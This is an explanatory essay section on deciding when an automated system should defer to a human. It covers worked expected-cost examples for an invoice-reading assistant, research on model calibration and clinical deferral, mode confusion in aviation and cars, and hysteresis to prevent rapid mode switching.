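Consider an assistant that reads invoices. Suppose a wrong amount costs £200 to put right, the user misreads one invoice in 200, and asking the user costs £2 in time. Asking then has an expected cost of 0.005 × £200 + £2 = £3, so the assistant should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 1.5%. The rule works only if the assistant's estimate of that chance is accurate:

| Estimated chance of error | True chance | True expected cost of answering | What the rule does | Cheaper choice |
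|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | £2 | Answers | Answer |
| 3% | 3% | £6 | Asks | Ask |
| 1% | 5% | £10 | Answers | Ask |
| 3% | 1% | £2 | Asks | Answer |

The overconfident assistant in the third row loses £7 on each such invoice, and the user never sees the cases that most needed their help. The underconfident assistant in the last row loses only £1 each time, but a user who is often asked unnecessary questions can get into the habit of approving everything.

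Developers can adjust a model's confidence to match how often it is correct on test data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks were often overconfident and that a simple correction helped considerably. But *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that confidence became less accurate as the inputs moved away from the training data. A sign detector trained without night images may therefore report high confidence at night and fail to hand over the function when it should.

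The person's error rate must also be the rate for the cases that the machine passes on. If users misread 4% of smudged invoices, asking about one has an expected cost of £10. The assistant should answer even with a 3% chance of error, because the expected cost is only £6. A team that used the user's average error rate would pass on too many difficult cases.

Medical screening suits this approach because doctors have time to examine the deferred cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a deferral system on past breast-screening data in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*. Compared with the usual double reading, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the test used stored images, it doesn't show how doctors would behave if they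 received only the deferred cases.

Deferral is much less useful for the no-entry alert. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts, so asking the pilot about a doubtful sign takes about as much time as an alert. The designers would do better to set the alert threshold by weighing the harm from a missed sign against the harm from a false alert.

### Mode confusion and rapid switching

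Mode confusion occurs when a person is mistaken about which mode a system is in. On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but one likely explanation was that the crew meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. In that mode, the same digits, "33", meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits.

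Cars that offer both Level 2 and Level 3 driving can cause the same confusion. The steering wheel moves by itself in both, but the driver may read a book only in Level 3. Designers can reduce the risk by having fewer modes and making them look and sound different. Under the NRC guidance that Higgins and colleagues found adequate, operators should also know who is responsible for what, when a change is about to happen, why, and that it has happened. Designers can test this by stopping a simulation at random moments and asking people who is performing each function.

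A mode that keeps changing is confusing even when it is displayed well. Higgins and colleagues describe a system that changes the allocation when an operator's performance crosses a set point. If performance drifts above and below that point every few seconds, the allocation changes just as often. The method of Hajnorouzi and colleagues doesn't rule this out. In seven sample rows from their simulation, the automation intervenes in the first, fifth and sixth and leaves the driver in control in the third, fourth and seventh. The researchers did not test whether a person could follow such changes.

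The remedy is to require a clear margin before switching back, as with a switch between a learned part and its backup. Suppose the no-entry alert switches off when visibility falls below 400 metres, and successive readings are 410, 390, 420, 380 and 430 metres. With a single threshold, the alert changes state four times. If it can switch back on only above 600 metres, it switches off once and stays off. Requiring visibility to stay above 600 metres for five minutes would also prevent a brief gap in the fog from switching it back on.

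Designers can also delay the first change when the trigger may be wrong. The European Commission's rules for self-parking cars allow a car to continue without stopping if it only appears to leave its operating domain because of a brief error in its estimated position. This is reasonable for a car that moves at no more than 30 kilometres per hour and still has to avoid every obstacle in its path. The one-second delay in Uber's test car also filtered out false triggers, but it began after the system had predicted a collision, only 1.2 seconds before impact.
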